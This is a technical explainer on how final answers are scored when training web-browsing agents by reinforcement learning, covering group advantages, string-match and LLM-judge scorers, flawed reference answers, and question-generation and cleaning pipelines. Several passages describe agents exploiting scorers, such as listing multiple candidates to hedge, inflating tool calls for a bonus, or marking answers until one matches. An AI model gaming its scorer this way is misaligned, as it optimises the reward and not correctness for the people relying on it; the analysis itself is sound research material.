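# Scoring final answers when training web-browsing agents: reference answers and LLM judges

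## How a browsing agent learns from the score of its final answer

A browsing agent is a language model that searches, opens or operates web pages over many steps to answer a question or complete a task. Developers often start by training an existing language model to imitate recorded examples of good research. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions on its own, a scorer rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a few lines of string-matching code or a second language model. It usually gives one score per attempt, when the agent gives its final answer or stops, and researchers call this score an outcome reward.

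The training algorithm has little information about success other than the score, so if the scorer rewards a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early browsing model that learned from human feedback. Later developers have mostly used automatic scorers, which are cheaper but also make mistakes.

### One episode, from question to reward

Tongyi DeepResearch is an open model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) includes a few of the questions generated for its training. One is about a military officer who governed a western North American territory and commanded a mounted infantry unit during a mineral discovery. His report on the discovery led to a commemorative coin. The unit was later renamed, joined a new division in the early 1920s, and changed places with another regiment in the 1930s.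 The agent has to name that other regiment. The stored answer, or reference answer, is "12th Cavalry Regiment".

The agent repeatedly writes out some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. The search tool returns a list of web results. The visit tool takes a web address and a stated goal, and returns a summary of the page. Other tools search scholarly work, run Python code and read files. On the regiment question, an attempt might search for the coin, open a page about it to identify the officer and the year, and then follow his unit through its renaming to the exchange. It could also pick the wrong officer early on and spend the next thirty steps on the wrong regiment. The episode ends when the agent marks a piece of text as its final answer. The full record of an attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, pages and final answer, is called a trajectory.

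The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. An attempt that goes wrong at the second step gets the same 0 as one that goes wrong only on the last page. The Tongyi team gives no extra credit for correct formatting, on the grounds that the imitation stage has already taught the format. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this choice. Adding a small reward for ending with an answer, even a wrong one, made almost no difference to their browsing agent.

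Some attempts reach the length limit before they produce an answer, and these could be scored 0. In preliminary experiments, however, the Tongyi team found that training on every failed attempt made learning much less stable and could eventually make the model collapse. So the team leaves some failed attempts, including some that hit the length limit, out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Attempts can also fail because search services time out, return inconsistent results or go down. The reward alone doesn't distinguish these faults from a bad search strategy, so the team put retries, cached results and backup services between the agent and the web.

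### Comparing attempts at the same question

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since the question may have been easy. The agent therefore usually attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. The difference is called the attempt's advantage.

Suppose the agent tries the regiment question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the two correct attempts, and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the six wrong ones, a third as strongly. The update skips text returned by the tools, because the model did not write it. Researchers call the model being trained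 the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action.

The Tongyi team adds a refinement called leave-one-out, which compares each attempt's score with the mean score of the other seven. Right attempts then get +0.857 and wrong ones −0.286. Both numbers are 8/7 of the earlier ones, so the relative weight of right and wrong attempts stays the same.

Whether to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards matters more. The original form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm of this family, does this. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, so dividing by it turns +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. Comparing groups with different numbers of successes shows the effect more clearly.

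| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage, correct / wrong | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / none | 0 |

Before division, a lone success counts for slightly more than each success in a pair (0.875 against 0.75). After division, it counts for about one and a half times as much. Wan and colleagues point out that division gives extra weight to questions whose rewards vary little, which are often too easy or too hard for the agent.

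Division also causes problems when the scorer gives fractions. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that searches with both text and images. Its scorer is a language model that gives partial credit and does not always give the same answer the same score. Without division, two attempts that score 0.80 and 0.30 get leave-one-out advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two attempts only 0.02 apart get +0.02 and −0.02. With division, both pairs get +1 and −1. Inconsistent scoring would then affect training as much as a real difference in quality, so *Long-MDR* does not divide.

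This division may not matter much in practice. Wan and colleagues compared GRPO with a variant that drops both this division and a second one, by length, and saw no clear gain for their browsing agent.

The first and last rows of the table matter more, because all eight attempts get the same score. If they all fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If they all succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The update multiplies by the advantage, so the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for questions that the agent solves only some of the time. The Tongyi team removes questions that the agent always or never solves, and keeps refreshing the set as the agent improves. Wan and colleagues made 256 attempts at each candidate question. From the harder of their two data sources, they kept only questions that the agent got right between 2.5% and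 10% of the time; for the easier source, the upper limit was 50%. This left 5,512 questions.

### What a long search adds

All of this works the same way for a model that solves a mathematics problem in a single response. But a browsing agent may take dozens of steps, and the one score at the end applies to all of them.

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt at a question whose answer was the skincare brand CeraVe. At step 22 the agent connected a key ingredient to CeraVe, and at step 35 it confirmed two more clues, about the company that bought the brand and that company's founder. At step 56 it dropped CeraVe and returned to a wrong candidate, and at step 64 it submitted a wrong answer. An outcome reward gives the whole attempt 0. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the advantage is negative, and training makes the good work at steps 22 and 35 less likely.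 Similarly, a blunder in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the search that found the answer.

Errors in crediting individual steps should average out over many attempts, because useful steps should turn up more often in attempts that succeed. Wan and colleagues derive, for a leave-one-out method, that the average update points in the direction that increases expected reward. The credit problem is therefore one of noise, which more attempts can reduce. But the scorer determines the reward, so more attempts won't correct for a scorer that consistently prefers some kind of wrong answer.

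Attempts are slow to generate, so developers cannot simply collect enough of them to remove the noise. Tai and colleagues collect 512 attempts for each training step, 16 for each of 32 questions, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per attempt in the later stages. Generating them took about 15 minutes per step at first and later averaged 25 minutes, with the slowest step taking 36. The reported model was trained for 25 such steps, or about 12,800 scored attempts, not counting a branch of training that they abandoned. *VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows a single attempt up to two and a half hours.

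Some researchers try to distribute the credit more carefully. Lu and colleagues have a language model work backwards from the reference answer to the clues an agent should have found, and then score each step against those clues. Step 22 above gets 1.8 out of 2, and step 56 gets 0.2. *Traverse* (2026) describes a method that divides a long search into segments and applies the final reward only to the last one, so that uncertain early exploration is neither rewarded nor penalized directly. Both methods still require a judgment of whether the final answer was right.

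### Answering a question and doing something on a website

So far the agent has answered questions, but many browsing agents carry out tasks on a website, clicking, typing and scrolling until they have, for example, found a product that meets several conditions. They are trained in the same loop but scored differently. Someone can store a short answer to a question about a regiment in advance, but a shopping task on a live site may have no such answer, because stock and prices change and several products may be equally suitable. Success may also depend on the state of the site, such as whether an item is in the basket or a filter is set correctly, rather than on the agent's final message.

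Researchers who host a copy of a website can often write code that checks the result, but this is much harder on the open web. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that use graphical interfaces, describes language models as the fallback for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train on live websites and use a language model for scoring. A typical run makes 43,200 calls to the scoring model, which cost about $545.

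A request for a research report, such as a ten-page market analysis, is a question, but as with the shopping task, no stored string could serve as its answer.

### Three kinds of scorer and two kinds of error

Scorers differ in what they look at and how they compare it.

- **String rules** compare the final answer with the reference by a fixed procedure. Exact match gives 1 if the two are identical after tidying up such things as capital letters and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap in words.
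- **A judge with a reference** is a language model that reads the question, the agent's answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers agree.
- **A judge without a reference** is a language model that decides from the task and the trajectory whether the agent did what the task required. Developers may give it a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one.

Any of these can produce false positives, where the scorer rewards a wrong result, or false negatives, where it rejects a correct one. Wan and colleagues found a false positive on a question about a composer's date of birth. The reference was 2 June 1943 and the agent answered June 3, 1943, but token F1 was 0.67 because two of the three words matched. The same set of answers included a false negative on a question about an island's population. The agent answered 56,000 and the reference was 56000, but token F1 was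 0 because of the comma.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong results that the scorer rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct results that it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives a number called J, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose rewards are unrelated to correctness. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot on hard questions. If the agent gets a question wrong in all eight attempts, there are no correct answers to reject, so false negatives cannot occur, but there are eight chances of a false positive. With perfect scoring, the agent would learn nothing from these attempts, but one false positive gives a wrong answer an advantage of +0.875.

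The open systems of early 2025 mostly used string rules. *Search-R1* (2025) reports training with exact match alone; its developers avoided a learned scorer partly because retraining one would take more resources and add complexity. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compares several string rules, and *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses token F1, which then became close to standard, according to *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026). LLM judges were already in use by then. OpenAI's *deep research system card* (February 2025) describes a language model that grades against reference answers or rubrics, and later that year the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a rubric judge for whole research reports. By 2026 judges had become a common choice in open work as well; a recent example is *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026).

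| System | Published | Scorer | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, OpenAI | February 2025 | Judge with a reference or a rubric | The judge reasons in writing |
| *Search-R1* | March 2025 | Exact match | No format reward |
| *R1-Searcher* | March 2025 | String rules | Compares exact match, a looser match and token F1; adds a format reward |
| *DeepResearcher* | April 2025 | Token F1 | −1 for a wrong format |
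| Tongyi DeepResearch, *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* | October 2025 | Match with a reference; method not named | 0 or 1; no format reward |
| *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* | December 2025 | Judge with a rubric | Scores the finished report |
| Agent of Wan and colleagues | February 2026 | Judge with a reference | Replaces token F1 |
| VSearcher, Zhang and colleagues | March 2026 | Judge with a reference | 0 or 1 |
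| OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues | June 2026 | Judge without a reference | Penalty for repeated format errors |
| LexiHorizon, Nong and colleagues | October 2026 | Judge of the answer's correctness | Five levels; bonus for tool use; penalties for bad format and repetition |
| Long-MDR, Tai and colleagues | October 2026 | Judge with a reference | Any value from 0 to 1; small bonus and penalties for behaviour |

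Group-relative training can magnify the small extras in the last column. Nong and colleagues give a fully correct answer 0.9 and add 0.5% of that for each tool call, up to 15%. A wrong answer earns no bonus. If a group has 16 fully correct attempts with no penalties, eight with 10 tool calls and eight with 20, the rewards are 0.945 and 0.99. Nong and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if half the group had answered wrongly. The bonus therefore trains the agent to make more tool calls, using a group that would otherwise have had no effect because all its rewards would have been equal.

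## Writing questions whose answers can be checked

A good training question for a browsing agent is hard to answer, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. Its answer is also short and definite, so a scorer can check each attempt easily. *Iris* (AllSpark Team, 2026) points out that questions people ask on the web are often too easy and that hand-written ones are expensive.

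Finding an answer usually takes much more work than checking one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports results for GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 very hard search questions. The model used about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer, but only 18 to verify one. A scorer with a stored reference answer does even less work, since it only compares two short texts.

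According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers got this asymmetry by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until nothing else satisfied them all. They confirmed that leading models failed to answer the question and that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the writers made the question harder.

### Building a question backwards from its answer

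Training takes thousands of questions, so developers have language models do what BrowseComp's writers did by hand. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. The invented example below follows its main steps.

The pipeline first picks a target that is uncommon but well documented. In this example, the target is a lighthouse called Carrow Light, and its name is stored as the reference answer. The pipeline then gathers linked facts from the web. The lighthouse was first lit in 1893. Its designer, Edith Marr, also designed a railway bridge that collapsed in 1921. The original lens is in Dunmouth Maritime Museum, a former fish cannery. One of the keepers, Tom Ashby, later wrote a prize-winning novel.

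The AllSpark Team gathers facts by following the links out of a web page and condensing the linked pages into a graph of entities and relations. The pipeline in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* starts from public knowledge graphs. Facts in these graphs are often incomplete and sometimes out of date, so the pipeline searches the web for each one before writing a question.

The next step is to pick a subgraph, a small connected part of all these facts. *WebSailor-V2* (2025) picks one with a random walk, because its graph is too dense to list every possible subgraph. Pang and colleagues choose clues that are each ambiguous alone but identify the target together. If Cᵢ is the set of things that fit clue i, and t is the target, then each Cᵢ must have at least a minimum number of members, and C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ ∩ … must equal {t}. Suppose the pipeline picks the date, the engineer and the museum.

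"Which lighthouse did Edith Marr design in 1893?" would take one search. The pipeline therefore obscures the clues, replacing names and dates with vaguer descriptions:

> A lighthouse first lit in the 1890s was the work of an engineer whose railway bridge later collapsed. Its original lens is in a museum inside a former fish cannery. What is the lighthouse called?

The pipeline already has the target, so it can check each clue directly. The agent has to start from the vague clues and may need to keep track of several possible engineers and museums at once. Pang and colleagues deliberately make the search harder by requiring the clues to identify the lighthouse, but not the engineer or the museum on their own.

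A model then tests whether the answer is unique by searching for a different lighthouse that fits every clue. Suppose 60 lighthouses fit the date, four fit the engineer and three fit the museum. Carrow Light is on all three lists, but so is Pell Light, which Marr also designed. The question has two valid answers, so the pipeline adds a clue about a keeper who became a prize-winning novelist. Five lighthouses fit that clue, including Carrow Light but not Pell Light. A strong model then tries the revised question from scratch, and the pipeline accepts the question only if the model reaches the stored answer with sources to support it. If an agent later solves the question in very few tool calls, the pipeline makes its clues even vaguer.

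*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) searches for rival answers in a loop of up to ten rounds. One model proposes two or three clues, a second looks for another answer that fits them, and a third adds a clue that rules out whatever the second found. This gives good evidence that the answer is unique but doesn't prove it, since a rival that few web pages mention is easy to miss.

Some pipelines use a weaker test. The AllSpark Team keeps a question if a model gets it wrong from memory but right when given the source graph. Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker*, apply the same two conditions to questions for an agent trained by imitation alone. The second condition catches broken chains of clues. *Iris* also presents it as a check against non-unique answers, but it can only catch rival answers that are in the graph. If the pages about Carrow Light never mentioned Pell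 Light, the three-clue question would pass.

A question can also have more clues than it needs. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out that some of the clues may already identify the answer, so an agent can skip the rest.

### Four ways a reference answer can fail

A reference answer can be wrong from the start, be one of several valid answers, leave something out, or go out of date. The table continues the lighthouse example.

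| Fault | Example | Correct answer rejected (false negative) | Wrong answer rewarded (false positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | The novelist really kept Pell Light, but a source page has it wrong and the reference is Carrow Light | "Pell Light" | "Carrow Light" |
| One of several valid answers | Both lighthouses fit, but the reference is only Carrow Light | "Pell Light" | None |
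| Incomplete | The question asks whose lenses the museum shows. The reference lists Carrow and Pell, but there is a third, from Stane | "Carrow, Pell, Stane" | "Carrow, Pell" |
| Out of date | The question asks where the Carrow lens is, and it has moved since | The new museum | The old museum |

All four faults affect both exact match and judges with a reference, because both treat the reference as correct. The judge that Wan and colleagues use is instructed not to work out the answer itself. For questions that ask for every item, it must also accept only answers with the same set of items as the reference, so it should reject the complete list of lenses. Some judges overrule the reference anyway, which can correct a fault or introduce one.

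Token F1 gives partial credit, but the faults remain. "Pell Light" scores 0.5 against "Carrow Light" because one of the two words matches, but so does any other lighthouse's two-word name ending in "Light". The complete list of three lenses scores 0.8 against the incomplete reference, while the incomplete list scores 1. A judge without a reference avoids all four faults but makes other errors.

Checks during construction can catch the first three faults. *LoHoSearch* (2026) builds its benchmark using a search agent to confirm that the stored answer meets every condition in the question. When the answer is a list, the pipeline in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) checks whether each item is valid and whether the list covers everything the question asks for.

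These checks can't catch an answer that goes out of date later. One remedy is to have the agent search a saved copy of web pages. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes an offline environment for quick experiments, built from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with questions generated specifically for it. The reference answers stay valid as long as the copy is in use, but the agent practises on something much tidier than the live web. Wan and colleagues' agent searches the live web, but half of its questions come from datasets published between 2017 and 2020, so some of their reference answers may be out of date.

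Estimates of how common these faults are vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. *FineVerify* (2026) reports 10 errors in 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. People reviewed only the questions that an automatic check had flagged, so the error rate is at least 5%. Zhu and colleagues reviewed by hand 100 of their own generated questions, which had already been through checks, and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than 10. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), which describes a Chinese benchmark, reports that 115 of 404 hand-written questions (28%) that had not yet been checked for uniqueness were ambiguous.

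### Cleaning an existing set of questions

Many developers train on questions that someone else wrote, so they have to check the questions for faults afterwards. Wan and colleagues began with 24,000 questions. Half came from three older datasets: Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA, and 2WikiMultiHopQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles). The other half came from GenQAv4, a newer and harder set.

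Gemini-2.5-Pro checked each question and its reference answers without seeing any web pages or agent attempts. It judged whether the question was clear and complete, whether every reference answer was correct, and whether no other correct answer existed. It explained its reasons, then answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". This cleaning removed 62% of the older questions and 39% of the GenQAv4 questions.

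Wan and colleagues give two examples of low-quality questions. One asks where *The Beach* was filmed in Thailand, identified only as the country where a man named Bodindecha was born. The reference answer is Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and a national park. The other asks for another film featuring "the cast member" of a film that has many cast members.

They then applied the difficulty filter described earlier. To pass it, a GenQAv4 question needed between 7 and 25 correct attempts out of 256, and a question from the older datasets needed between 7 and 128. Each source ended up with 2,756 questions, so 23% of the original 24,000 remained. Even if they tested only the questions that survived cleaning, the filter took about three million attempts.

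Even after this, many groups of attempts give no training signal at first because every attempt fails. Wan and colleagues train with eight attempts per question. If the success rate is 2.5%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.975⁸, or 82%. If it is 10%, the chance falls to 43%. At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all eight get the same result is below 1%.

A difficulty filter cannot replace cleaning, because a faulty reference can make an easy question look hard. Suppose Carrow Light and Pell Light are both correct answers, but the reference lists only Carrow Light. If the agent answers "Pell Light" 230 times out of 256 and "Carrow Light" 20 times, its measured success rate is 8%, within the range for GenQAv4, but its true success rate is 98%. The question would pass the filter, and training would push the agent from one correct answer towards another. A question with a wrong reference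 can also pass if a few attempts repeat the mistake.

Cleaning the training questions and filtering them by difficulty improved the agent's average test score, and fewer groups ended with identical rewards. Wan and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two steps, so it is unclear how much the cleaning contributed. They had also cleaned most of the test benchmarks with the same model and prompt, so cleaning the training questions made them more like the test questions. This could account for some of the gain.

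### What a cleaning model may wrongly discard

Removing 62% of a dataset raises the question of how many good questions went with the bad. The two published examples are reasonable rejections, but they say little about the thousands of others. A model that works from memory is likely to make certain mistakes:

- It may reject a correct answer that it has never come across, especially if "Unsure" counts as a rejection. Obscure facts are the ones an agent most needs to search for.
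- It may reject an answer that became correct after its own training ended.
- It may find fault with a reference that is right but more or less specific than another answer, such as a city instead of a building in that city. A judge could often score such a question without trouble.

The first mistake is a problem because *Iris* and *OpenSeeker* both describe discarding questions that a model can answer from memory, and those are the questions a cleaner can most easily confirm from memory. Using both filters could leave few questions about obscure facts. One result from Wan and colleagues suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main reason their cleaner rejected questions. The harder dataset lost a smaller share of its questions, and a cleaner that mostly rejected unfamiliar facts would probably have removed more of it.

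Comparing a model's repeated attempts at a question can help identify flawed questions, but it can also lead to good ones being removed. *SearchArt* (2026) describes discarding user-style questions when a model's answers differ between attempts. Different answers may mean that a question is ambiguous, or only that it is hard and the model sometimes gets it wrong, which is the kind of question reinforcement learning needs. *KARL* (2026) describes a more careful method. A model sees the question, the reference answer and the final answers from all the attempts, and removes the question if it seems ambiguous or the reference seems wrong. This could still fail if many attempts make the same mistake, because their agreement can make a correct reference look wrong.

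The direct way to measure these losses would be to have people with a search engine check a sample of the rejected questions.

### Storing several valid answers

An ambiguous question can still be useful if the scorer accepts every valid answer. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) test this in *A²Search* with agents that search a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. The researchers start with 49,938 questions from Natural Questions and two datasets that require several steps of reasoning, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and look for missing answers in four steps.

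1. Five existing search agents attempt each question 16 times each, for about 3.99 million attempts in total.
2. A language model removes answers that mean the same as the reference. If none of an agent's 16 attempts at a question matches the reference, all 16 go, on the assumption that the question is beyond that agent. After the removal of duplicates, 208,829 attempts remain.
3. Four stronger models read each remaining attempt and decide whether the evidence in it supports its answer. An answer needs at least three votes, and 19,529 attempts pass.
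4. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "five" and "5".

This process found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions: 27.6% in MuSiQue, 19.3% in Natural Questions and 7.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA. For example, one question asks what the primary male hormone is derived from. The reference answer is cholesterol, the original source of testosterone, but androstenedione, which the body converts directly into testosterone, is also a fair answer.

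Two of the researchers checked samples of 100 accepted answers. They agreed with 96% of those that had at least three votes, but only 64% of those that had at least one. However, requiring three votes instead of one loses roughly half of the valid alternatives. At those rates, about 36,500 of the 56,986 attempts that pass with one vote would be valid, compared with about 18,700 of the 19,529 that pass with three.

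Because of the second step, the method also cannot correct a wrong reference. Good agents may never match it, so the process discards their attempts and the wrong reference stays in the training set.

Ambiguity of this kind probably explains only part of the 62% from Wan and colleagues. Two of their three older datasets were Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and even doubling the shares that Zhang and colleagues found in those two, to allow for missed alternatives, gives 39% and 14%. The rest of the 62% would be badly worded questions, wrong references and good questions that the cleaner rejected.

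Zhang and colleagues train on questions with several answers by letting the agent submit a list. Precision is the share of submitted answers that match a stored answer, and recall is the share of stored answers that the agent found. Their harmonic mean is F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Unlike token F1, which measures overlap in words, F measures overlap in whole answers. If at least one answer matches, the reward is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F). If none does, the reward is 0.1, or 0 if the format is invalid.

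| Stored answers | Agent's answers | Precision | Recall | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrow, Pell | Carrow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Carrow, Pell | Carrow, Pell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrow, Pell | Carrow, Pell, Stane | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Carrow | Carrow, Stane | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Carrow | Stane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The reward solves the original problem, since an agent that answers only "Pell Light" now gets 0.87. But it also encourages hedging. Suppose a question has one valid answer and the agent considers two candidates equally likely. Listing both always scores 0.87, while picking one scores 0.55 on average. A single answer scores higher on average only if the agent is more than about 85% sure of it.

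For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a second agent, SinSearch, on the same questions with only the original references. They measured F on test questions, using exact match for each answer. On four benchmarks whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the A²Search model with 3 billion parameters averaged 43.1, against 35.8 for SinSearch, and the one with 7 billion averaged 48.4, against 44.4. The 7-billion model also beat ReSearch-32B, an earlier search agent several times its size, which averaged 46.2.

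Some of this gain may come from hedging, because the test measure rewards it too. When a question has one stored answer, listing two candidates, one of them right, gives an F of 0.67, while picking one of the two at random gives 0.5 on average. The larger A²Search model gave more than one answer to 47% of the MuSiQue test questions, although Zhang and colleagues found alternatives for only 19.7% of them. Either the model hedges, or their search missed many valid answers, or both.

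AmbigQA is a better test, because people have annotated its questions with alternative answers, about 2.1 per question on average. The larger A²Search model scored 48.1 on it and the larger SinSearch model scored 44.6; the smaller models scored 43.1 and 38.2. A²Search also did slightly better than an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on AmbigQA itself, which scored 47.5 at the larger size and 40.4 at the smaller.

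## Scoring by string rules: exact match and word overlap

When a question has a short reference answer, a few lines of code can score an attempt by comparing its text with the reference, without modeling what either means. This takes almost no compute, but it can't distinguish a rewording from a mistake.

### From final answer to score

Exact match has three steps:

1. The scorer extracts the text that the agent marked as its final answer. If there is none, the score is 0. If there are several, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, read only the last one. Otherwise an agent could mark one candidate after another until something matched.
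2. It normalises the answer and the reference. Wan and colleagues convert both to lower case and remove punctuation. A common fuller version, from the reading benchmark SQuAD, also removes "a", "an" and "the".
3. It gives 1 if the answer is now identical to any of the stored references, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 replaces the last step with a count of shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

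F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

If a question has several reference answers, the answer gets its highest score against any of them (*PiCA*, 2026). A third rule, cover exact match, gives a score of 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.

Suppose the question is which museum has the original lens from Carrow Light, and the reference is "Dunmouth Maritime Museum". The table uses the fuller normalisation.

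| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dunmouth Maritime Museum. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maritime Museum, Dunmouth | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The museum in the old cannery at Dunmouth | Yes | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Dunmouth Railway Museum | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dunmouth Maritime Museum or Stane Maritime Museum | Undecided | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Exact match rejects two correct answers. Token F1 accepts one of them, but scores the railway museum, which is wrong, above the correct description of the cannery. If these five attempts formed a group, exact match would give the first an advantage of +0.8 and each of the others −0.2. Token F1 would give the railway museum −0.08 and the cannery −0.30, so training would discourage the correct answer about four times as strongly as the wrong one.

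Small details of the code change these scores. If the normalisation keeps "the", the first answer fails exact match and its F1 drops to 0.86. The scores in the table count every occurrence of a word, but Wan and colleagues and *PiCA* define overlap between sets of words, so a repeated word counts once. With that definition, the undecided answer scores 0.75, higher than the railway museum answer.

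Looser normalisation accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a published scorer for BrowseComp-Plus that removes years, bracketed qualifiers and some first names, and ignores word order, before a language model judges the answer. Without the years, "1996 Summer Olympics" and "2000 Summer Olympics" are the same text. Because such normalisation can let a partial answer pass, *TreeFlex* adds a stricter second check, which also rejects some correct answers.

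### Training on each rule

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* compares the two rules directly. The researchers copied the set-up of *Search-R1*, in which an agent searches a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia and receives the top three passages for each query. They trained the models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt's reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic, instead of with a group average.

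One version of each agent trained on exact match and another on token F1. A third trained on token F1 with two penalties:

reward = F1 − 0.1 if the agent never searched − 0.1 if it never answered

The table gives each agent's average score on seven question-answering datasets.

| Reward in training | 7B, by exact match | 7B, by token F1 | 3B, by exact match | 3B, by token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
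| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Plain F1 training did worse than exact-match training even when the test measure was F1. F1 training with the penalties did better than exact-match training, but on the larger model its lead was only 0.007 when measured by exact match, and the agent trained on exact match was ahead on two of the seven datasets. The exact-match agents had no penalties, so the comparison doesn't show which rule is better when both have them. The 0.007 lead is also smaller than the gain from dropping the prompt's instruction to reason in writing before each action, which raised the larger model's score from 0.403 to 0.422.

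String rules produced all of these test scores too. If an agent gave more correct answers but worded them unexpectedly, exact match would give it no credit for them, and F1 would give only partial credit. Training on exact match also teaches an agent how the references are worded, which helps on these tests but may not help a person asking a question. An LLM judge could recognise paraphrases, and Wan and colleagues eventually trained with one instead of token F1.

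### How an agent stops answering

Training on plain F1 was unstable. At times the agent's overall accuracy fell sharply, mostly because it gave an answer in far fewer attempts. When it did answer, its accuracy stayed fairly steady.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* attributes this to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0. The effect is easy to see with a group average as the baseline, although PPO uses a critic. Suppose that in eight attempts the agent gives two correct answers, three wrong answers that share no words with the reference, and no answer three times. The mean reward is 0.25, so the wrong and missing answers all have an advantage of −0.25. If none of the eight is correct, every advantage is 0. In both cases, training does not favour a wrong attempt over giving up.

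The penalty scores missing answers lower than wrong ones. If five attempts are wrong and three have no answer, the mean reward is −0.0375. The wrong answers then have an advantage of +0.0375 and the missing ones −0.0625, so the agent learns to give an answer even when every attempt in the group fails. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would turn these advantages into +0.77 and −1.29, which would strongly encourage the agent to guess.

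Scoring wrong and missing answers both as 0 allows this collapse but can't be its whole cause. Neither rule ever scores an answer below 0, so on average answering is never worse than not answering. Exact match also scores both as 0, and it gives more zeros than F1, yet it was the more stable reward in this comparison. With the older prompt, which required written reasoning, training on exact match collapsed too. In one late example, the agent found a date and then repeated it over and over in its reasoning without submitting it. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the trigger is still unknown.

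### Experiments that favour word overlap

Two other comparisons on search agents had the opposite result. *R1-Searcher* reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base trained with each of the three rules as the reward. The agents' average cover exact match score over three datasets was 39.7 after training on exact match, 59.5 after training on cover exact match and 60.6 after training on token F1.

The gap between the two agents on 2WikiMultiHopQA is suspiciously large. The exact-match agent scored 29.0 there against the F1 agent's 63.6, compared with 62.0 against 65.4 on HotpotQA. Its token F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was just 30.0, so its wrong answers shared almost no words with the references. That would fit an agent that often gave no answer or made short guesses, and it looks more like a training run that went wrong than a consistent disadvantage of exact match. The set-up also deducted 2 points for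 a wrong format, so the F1 agent already had a reason to finish with a proper answer.

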